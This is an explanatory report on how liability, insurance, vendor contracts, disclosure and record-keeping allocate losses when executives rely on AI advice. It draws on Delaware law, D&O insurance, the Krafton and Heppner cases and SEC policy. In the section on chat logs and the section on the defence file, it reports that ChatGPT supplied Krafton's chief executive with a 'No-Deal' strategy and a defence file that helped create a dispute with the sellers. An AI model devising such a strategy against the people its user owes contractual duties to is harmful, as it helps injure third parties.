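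Some laws go further and punish the officers responsible for an area even if they didn't know about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, over rodents in a warehouse. He had left sanitation to subordinates, but he had the authority to fix the problem and knew of earlier failures. He was fined $50 on each of five counts, but the penalties can be much heavier. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of the egg producer Quality Egg were each sentenced to three months in prison, although prosecutors didn't have to prove that they had known the eggs were contaminated.

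An executive who relied on an AI system to manage food safety would probably have no better defense than Park had for relying on his subordinates. The penalties are criminal, so they punish the executive but don't necessarily compensate anyone who fell ill.

Wage laws can make executives pay victims directly. In California, an officer who causes certain wage violations can be personally liable for them, for instance if she knowingly lets a scheduling system erase overtime. But courts generally allow claims under the main federal employment discrimination laws only against employers, not individual managers, so a rejected applicant usually can't use those laws to sue the executive who bought the screening software.

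### Losses without a legal claim

Some people lose a great deal from a bad AI-assisted decision and can't sue anyone. Suppose a software company's chief executive asks an AI system how many support staff she will need. It forecasts a sharp drop in customers' questions, so she dismisses 300 people. The drop never comes, and six months later she is hiring again. If each of the 300 earned $70,000 a year and took six months to find similar work, they lost $10.5 million in wages in total.

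In most of the United States, employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including a mistaken forecast. Federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. Workers who didn't get it can claim up to 60 days' pay, but that compensates them only for the missing notice. They would have a stronger case if the AI system had selected mostly older workers for dismissal, because they could then sue for age discrimination.

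The 45 workers at Commonwealth Bank of Australia had somewhat more protection. Under Australian law, it matters whether an employer still needs someone to do the job, so their union could dispute whether the bank did. If the voice bot had actually reduced the work and then failed a year later, the bank could probably have dismissed them lawfully.

Other businesses can also lose money without a remedy. A café might close after the office next door dismisses half its staff, and a supplier might build a new workshop for orders that the customer never promised to place. Courts generally don't award damages for negligence when the only harm is financial and the two sides had no contract or other special relationship. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from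 their homes. One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can affect so many people that no company could insure against all of their losses.

Customers may pay more because an AI system overestimated what a company needed to charge. Their only remedy is usually to buy elsewhere, unless the company colluded with rivals, deceived its customers or broke a specific pricing law.

People can also have a good claim and never learn of it. Claims Journal cites surveys showing that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet few applicants have sued over them. Lawyers think one reason is that many applicants don't know software screened them. An applicant who gets a rejection email an hour after applying may suspect this, but she can't see whether the system also rejected most other people her age.

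## How indemnity, insurance and vendor contracts move the cost

A director who loses a lawsuit may be able to have her company or an insurer pay what she owes. The company may recover part of its own costs from an insurer or, less often, from the vendor of the AI system. Most of these arrangements are in place before an executive uses the system.

### What a company may reimburse

Section 145 of the Delaware Code lets a company indemnify its directors and officers, but what it may pay depends on the kind of suit. If customers or investors sue a director on their own behalf, the company may pay her legal expenses and any judgment, fine or settlement. In a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, it may pay only her expenses.

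The company can normally reimburse her only if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was not harming its interests. Directors who are not defendants in the case usually decide whether she did, though they can leave the question to independent lawyers or the shareholders. Settling a case does not by itself show bad faith. The company must pay her expenses if she defeats the claim, even on a technicality. If a court finds her liable to the company, the company needs the court's permission to pay even her expenses.

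The rule on derivative suits prevents a company from returning settlement money to the person who paid it. Suppose the appliance maker's finance chief agrees to pay the company $10 million to settle a derivative suit over the thermostat purchase. If the company reimbursed her, it would give back the $10 million and still owe its lawyers. Many other states follow the same principle, according to Senior, Sharkey and Norton in *The Rise of Shareholder Derivative Actions*, a paper from the insurance broker Gallagher.

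A company may also pay a director's defence costs while the case is under way, provided she promises to repay them if she turns out not to be entitled to them. Many companies commit to this in advance. Without these payments, a director might have to settle a weak claim because she couldn't afford to fight it.

In *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, Irvin, Tucker and colleagues suggest updating indemnification agreements for AI. Many agreements already treat a director as having acted in good faith if she relied on information from the company's officers. The suggested wording adds that this includes information created wholly or partly with AI. It would help a director who relied on the finance chief's AI-assisted slide, but not one who asked a chatbot herself, because no officer gave her the answer. It also couldn't let the company reimburse a derivative settlement, because a contract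 can't override section 145.

### The three parts of a directors' and officers' policy

Section 145 does let a company buy insurance for its leaders against liabilities that it could not reimburse itself. The directors' and officers' (D&O) policy of a listed company usually has three parts:

| Part | Whom it protects | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | Directors and officers | Losses that the company cannot, may not or will not reimburse, such as a derivative settlement or legal costs after the company goes bankrupt |
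| Side B | The company | Its cost of indemnifying directors and officers |
| Side C | The company | Its own losses in securities claims, such as an investor class action |

Under Sides B and C, the company pays the first part of each claim itself, an amount called the retention. Side A typically has no retention. Senior and colleagues describe a derivative case that ended with governance reforms and several million dollars in lawyers' fees. The insurer paid nothing because the total was below the company's $5 million retention.

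The three parts of a directors and officers policy usually share one limit. If a company has $50 million of cover and uses $45 million to settle an investor lawsuit, its directors have only $5 million left for a derivative suit over the same events. Many companies therefore buy extra Side A cover that only individuals can use. *Strategic considerations in settling parallel securities litigation and derivative litigation* (Wright, 2025) advises defendants facing both kinds of suit to plan the settlements together so that insurance pays as much as possible.

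D&O policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but Irvin and colleagues point out that the exclusion often applies only if the director admits the misconduct or a court establishes it in a final ruling. A settlement usually involves neither, so an executive accused of fraud has a strong reason to settle before judgment, while the insurer still has to pay.

### How often leaders pay from their own pockets

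In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) looked for outside directors of American public companies (board members with no management job) who had paid damages or legal costs without reimbursement. Settlement documents often don't show who paid, so they also interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers and brokers. They found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies from 1991 to 2004 alone.

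The Trans Union case, *Van Gorkom*, was one of the 13. It settled for $23.5 million, but the company had only $10 million of D&O insurance. According to the public account, the Pritzker family, which controlled the buyer, paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Van Gorkom made the donation for several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

Ten of the 13 cases concerned careless decisions or poor oversight, and Trans Union was the only solvent company among them. At WorldCom, which had gone bankrupt after an accounting fraud, twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million of their own money in 2005. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million in a separate pensions case. Such payments require what Black and colleagues call a "perfect storm" of a bankrupt company, damages larger than its insurance, a strong securities claim, and directors who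 were at fault and rich enough to be worth pursuing.

Directors can also lose money if the company has too little insurance to defend them. Two directors of Ramtek, a computer graphics company without D&O cover, paid a combined $300,000 to settle, plus their legal fees. In such cases, settling may cost even an innocent director less than successfully defending the case.

Later data show much the same pattern. *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) found that outside directors had paid in 13 of 660 settlements of suits filed between 2000 and 2005. The earlier count was also 13, over 25 years, perhaps because many of these suits settled after that search had ended. For suits filed from 2006 to 2010, insurers paid the full settlement in 58% of cases, part of it in 28% and nothing in 15%. Officers contributed their own money in 2%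 of settlements and outside directors in none, although some suits were still pending. The median payment by an officer was $600,000.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, penalised individuals far more often than investors' class actions did. Klausner and colleagues compared 65 class actions with parallel SEC cases. In 60 of them, the SEC fined an individual or banned one from leading a public company. An officer paid towards the investors' settlement in only five of those 60.

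These figures are old and leave out derivative suits, and there have been exceptions since. Six former directors of Peregrine, a bankrupt software company, settled for $55.95 million, and industry experts expected much of it to come from personal assets, according to Mondaq (2009). Volkswagen was solvent when it settled with former executives over its diesel emissions scandal for $351 million. Four of them paid up to $10 million each, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Recent D&O Claims Developments* (2022). Together, they paid at most about 11% of the settlement.

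### Who funded the Boeing settlement

In November 2021, the first oversight suit against Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, none of which the directors paid. The settlement agreement, quoted in The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' and officers' insurance, provided that no person "other than the Insurers" had to pay any of it. The directors did not admit wrongdoing.

Boeing received the $237.5 million settlement, minus deductions for the shareholders' lawyers, according to its *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021). The lawyers could ask for up to 12.5%, or about $29.7 million, which would leave Boeing $207.8 million. The two 737 MAX crashes had cost the company more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021), so the insurers covered roughly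 1% of the loss and shareholders bore most of the rest.

Insurance can pay even when the defendants are wealthy. Meta shareholders sought $8 billion from Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former leaders over violations of Facebook users' privacy. The defendants denied the allegations and settled for $190 million on the second day of the trial. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance paid the settlement, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. A Delaware court approved the deal in 2026.

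Such settlements have become more common. Senior and colleagues studied 40 derivative settlements of about $30 million or more between 2005 and 2023. More than half, worth almost $4 billion, came in the last four years. Gallagher has an interest in emphasising the trend because it earns money by arranging insurance, but the settlements are real. The trend makes it more important for directors to know whether their insurers will also pay for claims about AI.

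### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered AI losses on the same terms as any others. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers became worried because one fault can produce many claims at once. For example, a faulty AI inspection system on a production line can approve thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Insurers also have few past losses to use in setting a price.

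In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for its D&O, professional liability and fiduciary policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, it also applies to statements and disclosures, which makes it relevant to investor suits. Rough Notes reports that AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have developed their own provisions restricting coverage for AI claims.

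Some exclusions apply only to generative AI, but their wording can be very broad. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Under that wording, an insurer might refuse to defend the appliance maker's directors because a chatbot had produced one figure on one slide, even if the shareholder's main complaint was that they had ignored the customer contracts.

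General liability insurance covers a company when it injures people or damages property. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use for this coverage, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work.

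ISO's definition covers models that are trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The dairy's model, which ranks trucks for inspection, may fall outside it. If the dairy had asked a chatbot which trucks to inspect, its insurer would have a much stronger argument for refusing to pay the customers who fell ill.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. She expected insurers to adopt the exclusions soon, but these requests do not show that any customer's policy has changed.

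Explicit AI exclusions were still rare in D&O policies in July 2026, according to Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026). Competition is one likely reason, since an insurer that added a broad exclusion could lose customers to one that didn't. Insurance Business' *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?* reports that plenty of insurers are willing to provide cover and that most have not started sending companies questionnaires about AI.

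Insurance professionals disagree about whether D&O policies need amending for AI. The D&O Diary (2026) and the insurer Allianz Commercial surveyed 250 of them, and 55.6% thought the policies did, but most of the written comments called existing policies adequate. The respondents were self-selected readers of a specialist blog, so the survey doesn't show what the whole industry thinks.

Who would bear the cost of an exclusion depends on the policy. If a general liability insurer refuses to pay the dairy's customers, the dairy has to pay them, and its shareholders bear the cost. If the dairy can't afford to pay them in full, the customers bear part of the loss themselves. The dairy's executives lose nothing directly unless they are personally liable.

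An exclusion in a D&O policy could affect executives much more. A solvent company can still reimburse them when investors sue, but it can't reimburse a derivative settlement, so without Side A cover the executive would have to pay it. Shareholders might also recover less, because few directors could pay anything close to $237.5 million. Companies that can't avoid an AI exclusion could ask the insurer not to apply it to Side A. They can also buy separate AI cover from Munich Re, the start-up Armilla and others.

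### What AI vendors agree to pay

A company that loses money after following an AI system's advice may want the vendor to compensate it. Vendors' standard contracts usually prevent this with a disclaimer, under which the vendor does not guarantee the output, and a liability cap, which limits what the vendor can owe. The vendor may also give an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims that others bring against the customer.

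OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 and Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 both generally capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months and excluded claims for lost profits. They also made the customer responsible for deciding whether the output was accurate and suitable for its purpose. Vendors revise their terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

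Both vendors also promised to defend paying customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. This could help a retailer whose AI-written advertisement resembles another company's, but it would not help the appliance maker, whose loss came from overpaying for a thermostat company rather than from an infringement claim.

Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability. A vendor that charges $200,000 a year can't easily take on the risk of a $900 million acquisition, especially since it doesn't know what the customer will do with the forecast. The same mistake could also affect thousands of customers at once. But the vendor knows more about the system's weaknesses than its customers do, and a low cap gives it less financial reason to fix them.

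The cap binds only those who agreed to it. The dairy's customers never signed the vendor's contract, so they could sue the vendor for their full losses if the law gives them a claim. But the cap could still limit how much the dairy recovers from the vendor for what it paid those customers.

### How a $100 million loss is divided

An invented bicycle maker shows how these arrangements work together. Its chief executive, who owns 0.5% of the shares, asks an AI system how many electric bicycles the company could sell. The forecast is high, so the company builds a second factory. She falsely tells investors that the forecast comes from signed orders. The expected orders never arrive, and the company closes the factory, loses $100 million and dismisses 200 people.

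After the company had committed the money but before the loss became public, investors bought 40% of the shares at prices that did not reflect it. The sellers avoided the loss. The buyers, who still hold their shares, bring a class action that settles for $20 million. The insurer pays $15 million under Side C, and the company pays the $5 million retention. The vendor pays its full liability cap of $200,000, equal to one year's fees, although it could probably dispute even that.

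The company's own loss is therefore $100 million plus $5 million, minus $200,000, or $104.8 million. If taxes and legal costs are ignored and the shares lose exactly as much value as the company does, the loss is divided like this:

| Who | How the amount arises | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.5% of $104.8 million | $524,000 |
| Suing investors | 40% of $104.8 million, minus the $20 million settlement | $21.92 million |
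| Other continuing shareholders | 59.5% of $104.8 million | $62.356 million |
| Insurer | Its part of the settlement | $15 million |
| Vendor | One year's fees | $200,000 |
| **Total** | | **$100 million** |

The dismissed workers' losses are in addition to this. If each earned $60,000 a year and took six months to find similar work, together they lost $6 million in wages. None of the settlement goes to them, because it compensates people who bought shares.

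The settlement redistributes the loss but does not reduce it. Since the suing investors own 40% of the company, they fund $2 million of its $5 million payment themselves. The other shareholders fund $2.975 million, although they did not make the false statement and may have believed it too. The settlement costs the chief executive, who made the statement, $25,000.

The insurer's $15 million is also partly shareholders' money. The company paid premiums for years and will probably pay more after this claim. Insurers set premiums to cover expected claims and their own costs, so shareholders of insured companies fund most of these settlements in the long run. A pension fund that bought some of its shares before the false statement and some after it would both help fund the settlement and receive part of it. If the investors' lawyers took a quarter of the settlement, only $15 million would reach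 the investors.

There are still reasons to allow such suits. They compensate people who relied on a false statement, and the threat of being sued may discourage executives from making one. But the deterrent is weak if a suit costs an executive $25,000 and her bonus for raising the share price is much larger.

If the company's policy had contained Berkley's AI exclusion and the insurer had successfully relied on it, the company would have paid the whole $20 million. The additional $15 million would have cost the chief executive only $75,000, through her shares. In a derivative suit that settled for the same $15 million, the exclusion would have left her to pay all of it herself, or as much as she could.

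A D&O policy pays for claims against an executive, but not for the salary she loses if the board dismisses her. If the bicycle maker's board dismissed her and she forfeited $4 million in unvested shares, she would lose more than seven times as much as she did on the shares she owned, even without a clawback of past pay.

Black and colleagues consider lost time, stress and damage to reputation the main risks for outside directors who do their job badly. Boeing fired its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in late 2019. Eight of the 13 directors on its board at the time of the crashes were due to leave by January 2022, according to Associated Press' *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021), though some may have left for other reasons. Krafton's shareholders, by contrast, reappointed Kim. Whether the bicycle maker's chief executive loses $524,000 or several million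 therefore depends mostly on her board.

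## What companies must disclose and record about AI advice

The bicycle maker's board can judge its chief executive only if it learns that her forecast came from an AI system, what she asked it and what she withheld from the board. She has little reason to volunteer any of this. A court can order her to hand over the conversation, but usually only after someone has sued and got past the early stages of the case. Shareholders' inspection rights and securities law apply sooner, but neither was designed to reveal how an executive made a decision.

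### Chat logs in court

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute, which can include chats with an AI system as well as emails. In the Krafton case, the chief executive's exchanges with ChatGPT proved damaging. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* explains that they became evidence because he had not sought the advice through a lawyer.

Will notes in a footnote that Kim admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the earnout. The sellers could still prove roughly what ChatGPT had answered because Kim had complained about the answer to Maria Park in a Slack message. The court could quote the "No-Deal" strategy because he had shared it with another executive. If he had kept both to himself and deleted them, the sellers might never have known that he had consulted a chatbot.

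A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant material. Park had warned Kim about a possible lawsuit before he turned to ChatGPT, so he could hardly have argued that he didn't expect one. Delaware's Court of Chancery can presume that lost messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party acted recklessly or intentionally. An executive who clears her chat history every Friday, long before anyone has complained, probably doesn't break the rule, even if the deleted chats concerned a purchase that fails two years later.

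### Heppner and the limits of privilege

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, rejected the argument that an executive's chat with an AI about a legal problem is confidential, as a talk with her lawyer would be. He believed his ruling was the first in the country on the question.

Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a former executive of the listed company GWG Holdings, with defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Heppner had used Claude to outline his possible defences after he knew he was a target of the investigation. He later gave the results to his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude.

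Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) found that Heppner's conversations with Claude failed at least two of these requirements. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to decide the matter. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and disclose them to regulators and others. Rakoff thought the purpose of the conversations was a closer question, but noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Heppner couldn't make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards.

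Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it didn't apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

The ruling comes from a single trial judge and does not bind other courts. It concerned a criminal case, documents that agents had seized with a warrant, and a publicly available AI system. A company whose contract forbids the vendor from training on its data or disclosing it would have a better argument that its exchanges with the AI system were confidential, though the system still wouldn't be a lawyer. Rakoff left open whether privilege could cover a client's exchanges with an AI system used on a lawyer's instructions, as it can cover communications with an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books.

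Other courts have been more protective of litigation work. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that a woman representing herself did not lose work product protection by using AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. Mondaq's *Three Courts, No Consensus* describes *Morgan v. V2X*, in which a federal court in Colorado also protected material prepared by a litigant without a lawyer and distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that a Texas judge then followed both rulings and expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning. Jones Walker, another firm, points to a similar ruling by a New York state court.

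The disagreement has limited relevance to business decisions, because all of these people were preparing for a legal fight. The appliance maker's finance chief asked for a sales forecast to help her decide whether to buy a company, and neither doctrine normally protects a request made for that purpose, even in Texas. The rulings could matter more to an executive like Kim, who was planning a takeover and its legal defence at the same time.

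### What shareholders can inspect

The sellers in the Krafton case could demand the company's internal messages because they sued over their own contract. A shareholder who brings a derivative suit has to describe specific wrongdoing before she can demand such messages. She gets her facts mainly through section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing.

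Until 2025 Delaware's statute did not define "books and records", and judges sometimes counted emails among them. In a 2019 case about the software company Palantir, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to see emails because the company had conducted the relevant business informally, and its formal records would not have given him enough information.

SB 21, the law that also made it harder to challenge directors' independence, replaced that approach with a list. The list includes the charter, board minutes, annual financial statements and materials that the board or a committee received in connection with its actions. The shareholder must also describe her purpose and the records she wants "with reasonable particularity". Supporters wanted to spare companies expensive searches of executives' inboxes based on weak suspicions. That concern is fair, since finding every AI chat at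 a large company could cost a great deal.

For the thermostat purchase, the shareholder could probably get the minutes and the finance chief's slide, but not the conversation that produced the slide, because nobody gave it to the board. She also wouldn't learn of any unfavourable forecasts the chief executive had discarded, because the slide would look the same if there had been none.

The list has exceptions. If a company has no board minutes, for example, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might include messages. A court can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential. That is hard to prove for a particular chat when she doesn't know whether it exists. If her suit survives a motion to dismiss, she can use the much broader powers of ordinary litigation,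 which section 220 does not restrict, but most suits over careless decisions end before that point.

### What companies must tell investors

The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out most of what American listed companies must report outside their financial statements, including their business, legal proceedings, main risks and results. It has no separate section on AI, but a company generally has to report on AI where it affects one of these subjects and is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

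In June 2024, SEC staff said they would check whether such reports clearly define what the company means by AI and describe its own situation instead of using boilerplate, according to Alston & Bird's *Navigating AI-Related Disclosure Challenges* (2024). The staff also wanted companies to have a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. If a filing is unclear, the staff can send the company a comment letter asking for changes. Mogilevich, Ho and Bee's *SEC Comment Letter Trend* found at least 92 comments about AI in a sample of letters sent since 2021.

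#### False claims about AI

The SEC can also punish companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled charges that they had made false or misleading claims about using AI. They paid a total of $400,000, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Delphia had said it used its clients' data in an AI system to pick investments, but it had not.

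More cases may follow. David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). But the SEC is bringing fewer cases overall. It brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained about $1.1 billion in the year to September 2026, continuing a decline (WilmerHale, 2026, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*).

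These cases are about companies that claimed to use more AI than they did. The law is much more lenient towards an executive who says nothing about her reliance on a chatbot. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the main antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements merely by staying silent, though it can by telling a half-truth. If the furniture retailer announced forty foreign stores without mentioning the AI forecast, investors would have little basis for a claim. They would have a real case if it said that its "experienced team had spent six months studying each market" when a chatbot had produced the whole study in an afternoon.

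#### The advisory committee's proposal

On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but can't make rules, recommended that companies disclose more about AI. Fourteen members voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025).

Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the recommendation's three parts. Companies should define what they mean by AI and disclose what board oversight of its use they have, if any. Where the effects are material, they should also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations, including their workforce, and how it affects their customers.

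The committee called current disclosure "uneven and inconsistent". It cited figures showing that 40% of S&P 500 companies provide AI-related disclosures and 15% disclose board oversight of AI, while 60% see AI as a material risk. The 40% figure was probably already out of date. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) reported that the draft drew partly on a 2024 report by Deloitte and a business school. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that about seven in ten S&P 500 companies reported AI as a material risk in filings available by August 2025.

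The figure for board oversight is better supported, because *AI in Focus in 2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) gives a similar one, just under 14%. Many companies were therefore warning investors about AI without telling them which directors, if any, were responsible for it.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins dismissed the idea before the committee voted. He argued that existing rules already require companies to report AI's material effects, and that those rules have lasted because they rely on materiality "rather than on ever-expanding checklists" (Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*). Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, doubted the need to "force conformity" when industries use AI differently. The next month, Atkins complained that Regulation S-K had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data centre, and that companies'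 disclosures under it often include information a reasonable investor wouldn't consider important (Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

At the end of October 2026, the Commission had still not adopted the recommendation as a rule. The SEC may instead change the terminology. Bramwell's (2026) *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* reports that President Trump said the agency plans to make the term mandatory. This would rename the technology without telling investors anything more about how companies use it.

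Atkins is right that a rule for every new technology would give investors too much to read. His argument is weaker for AI advice to leaders, because materiality usually depends on the decision and not on who helped make it. When the appliance maker announces a $900 million purchase, investors learn the price, but existing rules don't specifically require the company to disclose that the growth forecast came from an AI system. The committee's proposal would probably not have changed this, since it concerned AI in a company's operations and products. A company could report thorough board oversight and describe its customer service bot in detail without disclosing that its chief executive asks a chatbot about every acquisition.

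### A record of one decision

A company could fill this gap by keeping a record of each major decision, made when the leader takes it. The record would contain the question she asked, the AI system and version, the answer, her reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and the signature of the person responsible. A board could require this record immediately as company policy. A stock exchange could require it of listed companies, or an insurer could make it a condition of cover.

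For the thermostat purchase, the record might have looked like this:

| Entry | What the finance chief might have entered | What a careful director could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Forecast this company's sales from the attached accounts" | She attached no customer contracts |
| System and version | The model's name and version, the date, and whether she used a company account | Whether the finance department had ever tested that version |
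| Answer | Growth of 30% a year, assuming that the two largest customers renew | The whole forecast depends on two renewals |
| Reasons for accepting it | "In line with the target's past growth" | Nobody had looked into the renewals |
| Signature | The finance chief, and the chief executive who recommended the purchase | Whom to ask |

The entry for the answer would have been the most useful, because the slide contained only the 30% and not the assumption about renewals. A director who saw that assumption would have had an obvious question to ask, and the company could have demanded a lower price or made part of the price depend on the contracts.

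The record would also have helped after the purchase failed, if the rule required the finance chief to attach it to the board papers. Shareholders could then inspect it under section 220 as material the board received in connection with its decision. If she only had to keep it on her own computer, it would be as hard to obtain as the chat itself.

A shareholder who obtained the record could show that the directors were given the crucial assumption and approved the purchase anyway. In Delaware the charter would probably still excuse them, but the board would have better grounds for dismissing the finance chief, and shareholders for voting against the directors. In Germany, where directors must prove that they were careful, a good record could save them money.

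Under the rule as described so far, a dishonest chief executive could ask an AI system for a forecast eleven times and record only the last answer. Every entry would be true, but the record would be misleading. He should therefore have to list every AI system he consulted on the decision and how many times he asked each for a forecast, and sign a declaration that the list is complete. A false declaration would be hard to explain as an oversight and would be evidence that he deliberately misled the board, which exculpation doesn't cover.

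### Paperwork, silence and the defence file

Critics of such rules have long complained that they produce paperwork instead of thought. Shibolet's *SEC IAC Approves AI Disclosure Recommendations* reports that the two committee members who voted against the SEC proposal did so partly because it would add procedural burdens. A decision record would be worse in one respect, because an executive could ask the chatbot that advised her to write her reasons for trusting it.

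This objection would be decisive if the rule applied to every use of AI. If a company had 200 managers who each consulted AI five times a day, and each record took ten minutes, they would spend about 167 hours a day on records, the work of 21 full-time employees. If the rule covered only decisions that need the board's approval, a company that made twelve a year and spent half a day recording each would need six working days a year. That is little compared with the lawyers' work on a single acquisition. It is harder to ensure that the recorded reasons are good. Directors could ask the signer to explain them at the meeting without notes, which would at least show whether she had read them.

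A more serious worry is that leaders would stop writing things down. Kim deleted his chats even without such a rule. An executive who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read her questions may use a personal account, have an assistant ask for her, or avoid the awkward questions. She ought to ask "What could go wrong with this purchase?", but the question would look bad in court if she then went ahead. Companies might also send every question through their lawyers to try to make it privileged, since *Heppner* leaves some room for that.

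Having a lawyer request a sales forecast doesn't make it privileged, because privilege protects only legal advice. The company can prevent some of the other evasion by giving executives an account that saves conversations automatically, so that records are kept unless someone deletes them. An executive who used another account and lied about it in the signed declaration could then be held responsible for the lie, but only if someone discovered it.

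Executives will be less candid with an AI if their conversations are recorded, and no design prevents this completely. One compromise is to give the board the short record and keep the full conversations where only a court or an internal investigator can open them. Executives could then explore bad outcomes without sharing every question with the board. They would still know that a judge might one day read the conversations, but they have kept writing emails despite the same risk.

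The third objection is that the record would become a ready-made defence file. At Krafton, ChatGPT gave Kim a strategy that helped create a dispute and included a defence file for it. The file was to contain memorandums on the contract and a log of all communications, and Krafton's staff began to assemble it.

The file didn't protect Krafton, because the court could compare it with private messages in which the same people discussed their real aims. A shareholder relying only on section 220 would have no such messages. She would see a signed, well-organised record showing that the directors had considered everything, and the directors' lawyers would quote it when they asked the court to dismiss her suit. A decision record could therefore make it harder to hold leaders responsible than having no record, if they alone decide what goes into it.

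The best way to verify a company's records of AI advice is to have someone else check them. An internal auditor who reports to the board's independent directors, not to the chief executive, could choose three records a year at random and compare each with the saved conversations. She would count the forecasts, check that the recorded answer matches the one the AI gave, and see whether an important warning was left out before the record reached the board. This would take a few days, and she wouldn't have to judge whether the decision itself was wise. If a company refused even this limited check, its directors would have good reason to doubt the records they were getting.

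## Pay and personal-liability rules for decision-makers

An honest record can show who made a decision, but it doesn't make that person pay for it. The bicycle maker's chief executive bore $524,000 of her company's $100 million loss, all through her shares. The company could make her bear more of the loss by taking back some of her pay, a regulator could fine her, and a legislature could limit how much of her liability the company or its insurer may cover. How well each measure works depends on whom it covers, what triggers it, how much money is at stake and how easily decision-makers can avoid it.

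### Clawbacks that depend on the accounts

American law has two compulsory clawbacks, and both depend on a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers only the chief executive and the finance chief. If misconduct led to the restatement, they must repay the bonuses and share-based pay they received in the year after the faulty accounts came out, plus any profit from selling the company's shares in that year. Courts have applied this even to executives who took no part in the misconduct. But only the SEC can enforce section 304, and its cases against public companies fell by an estimated 30% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Haynes and Boone's *SEC Enforcement Highlights FY 2025* (2026).

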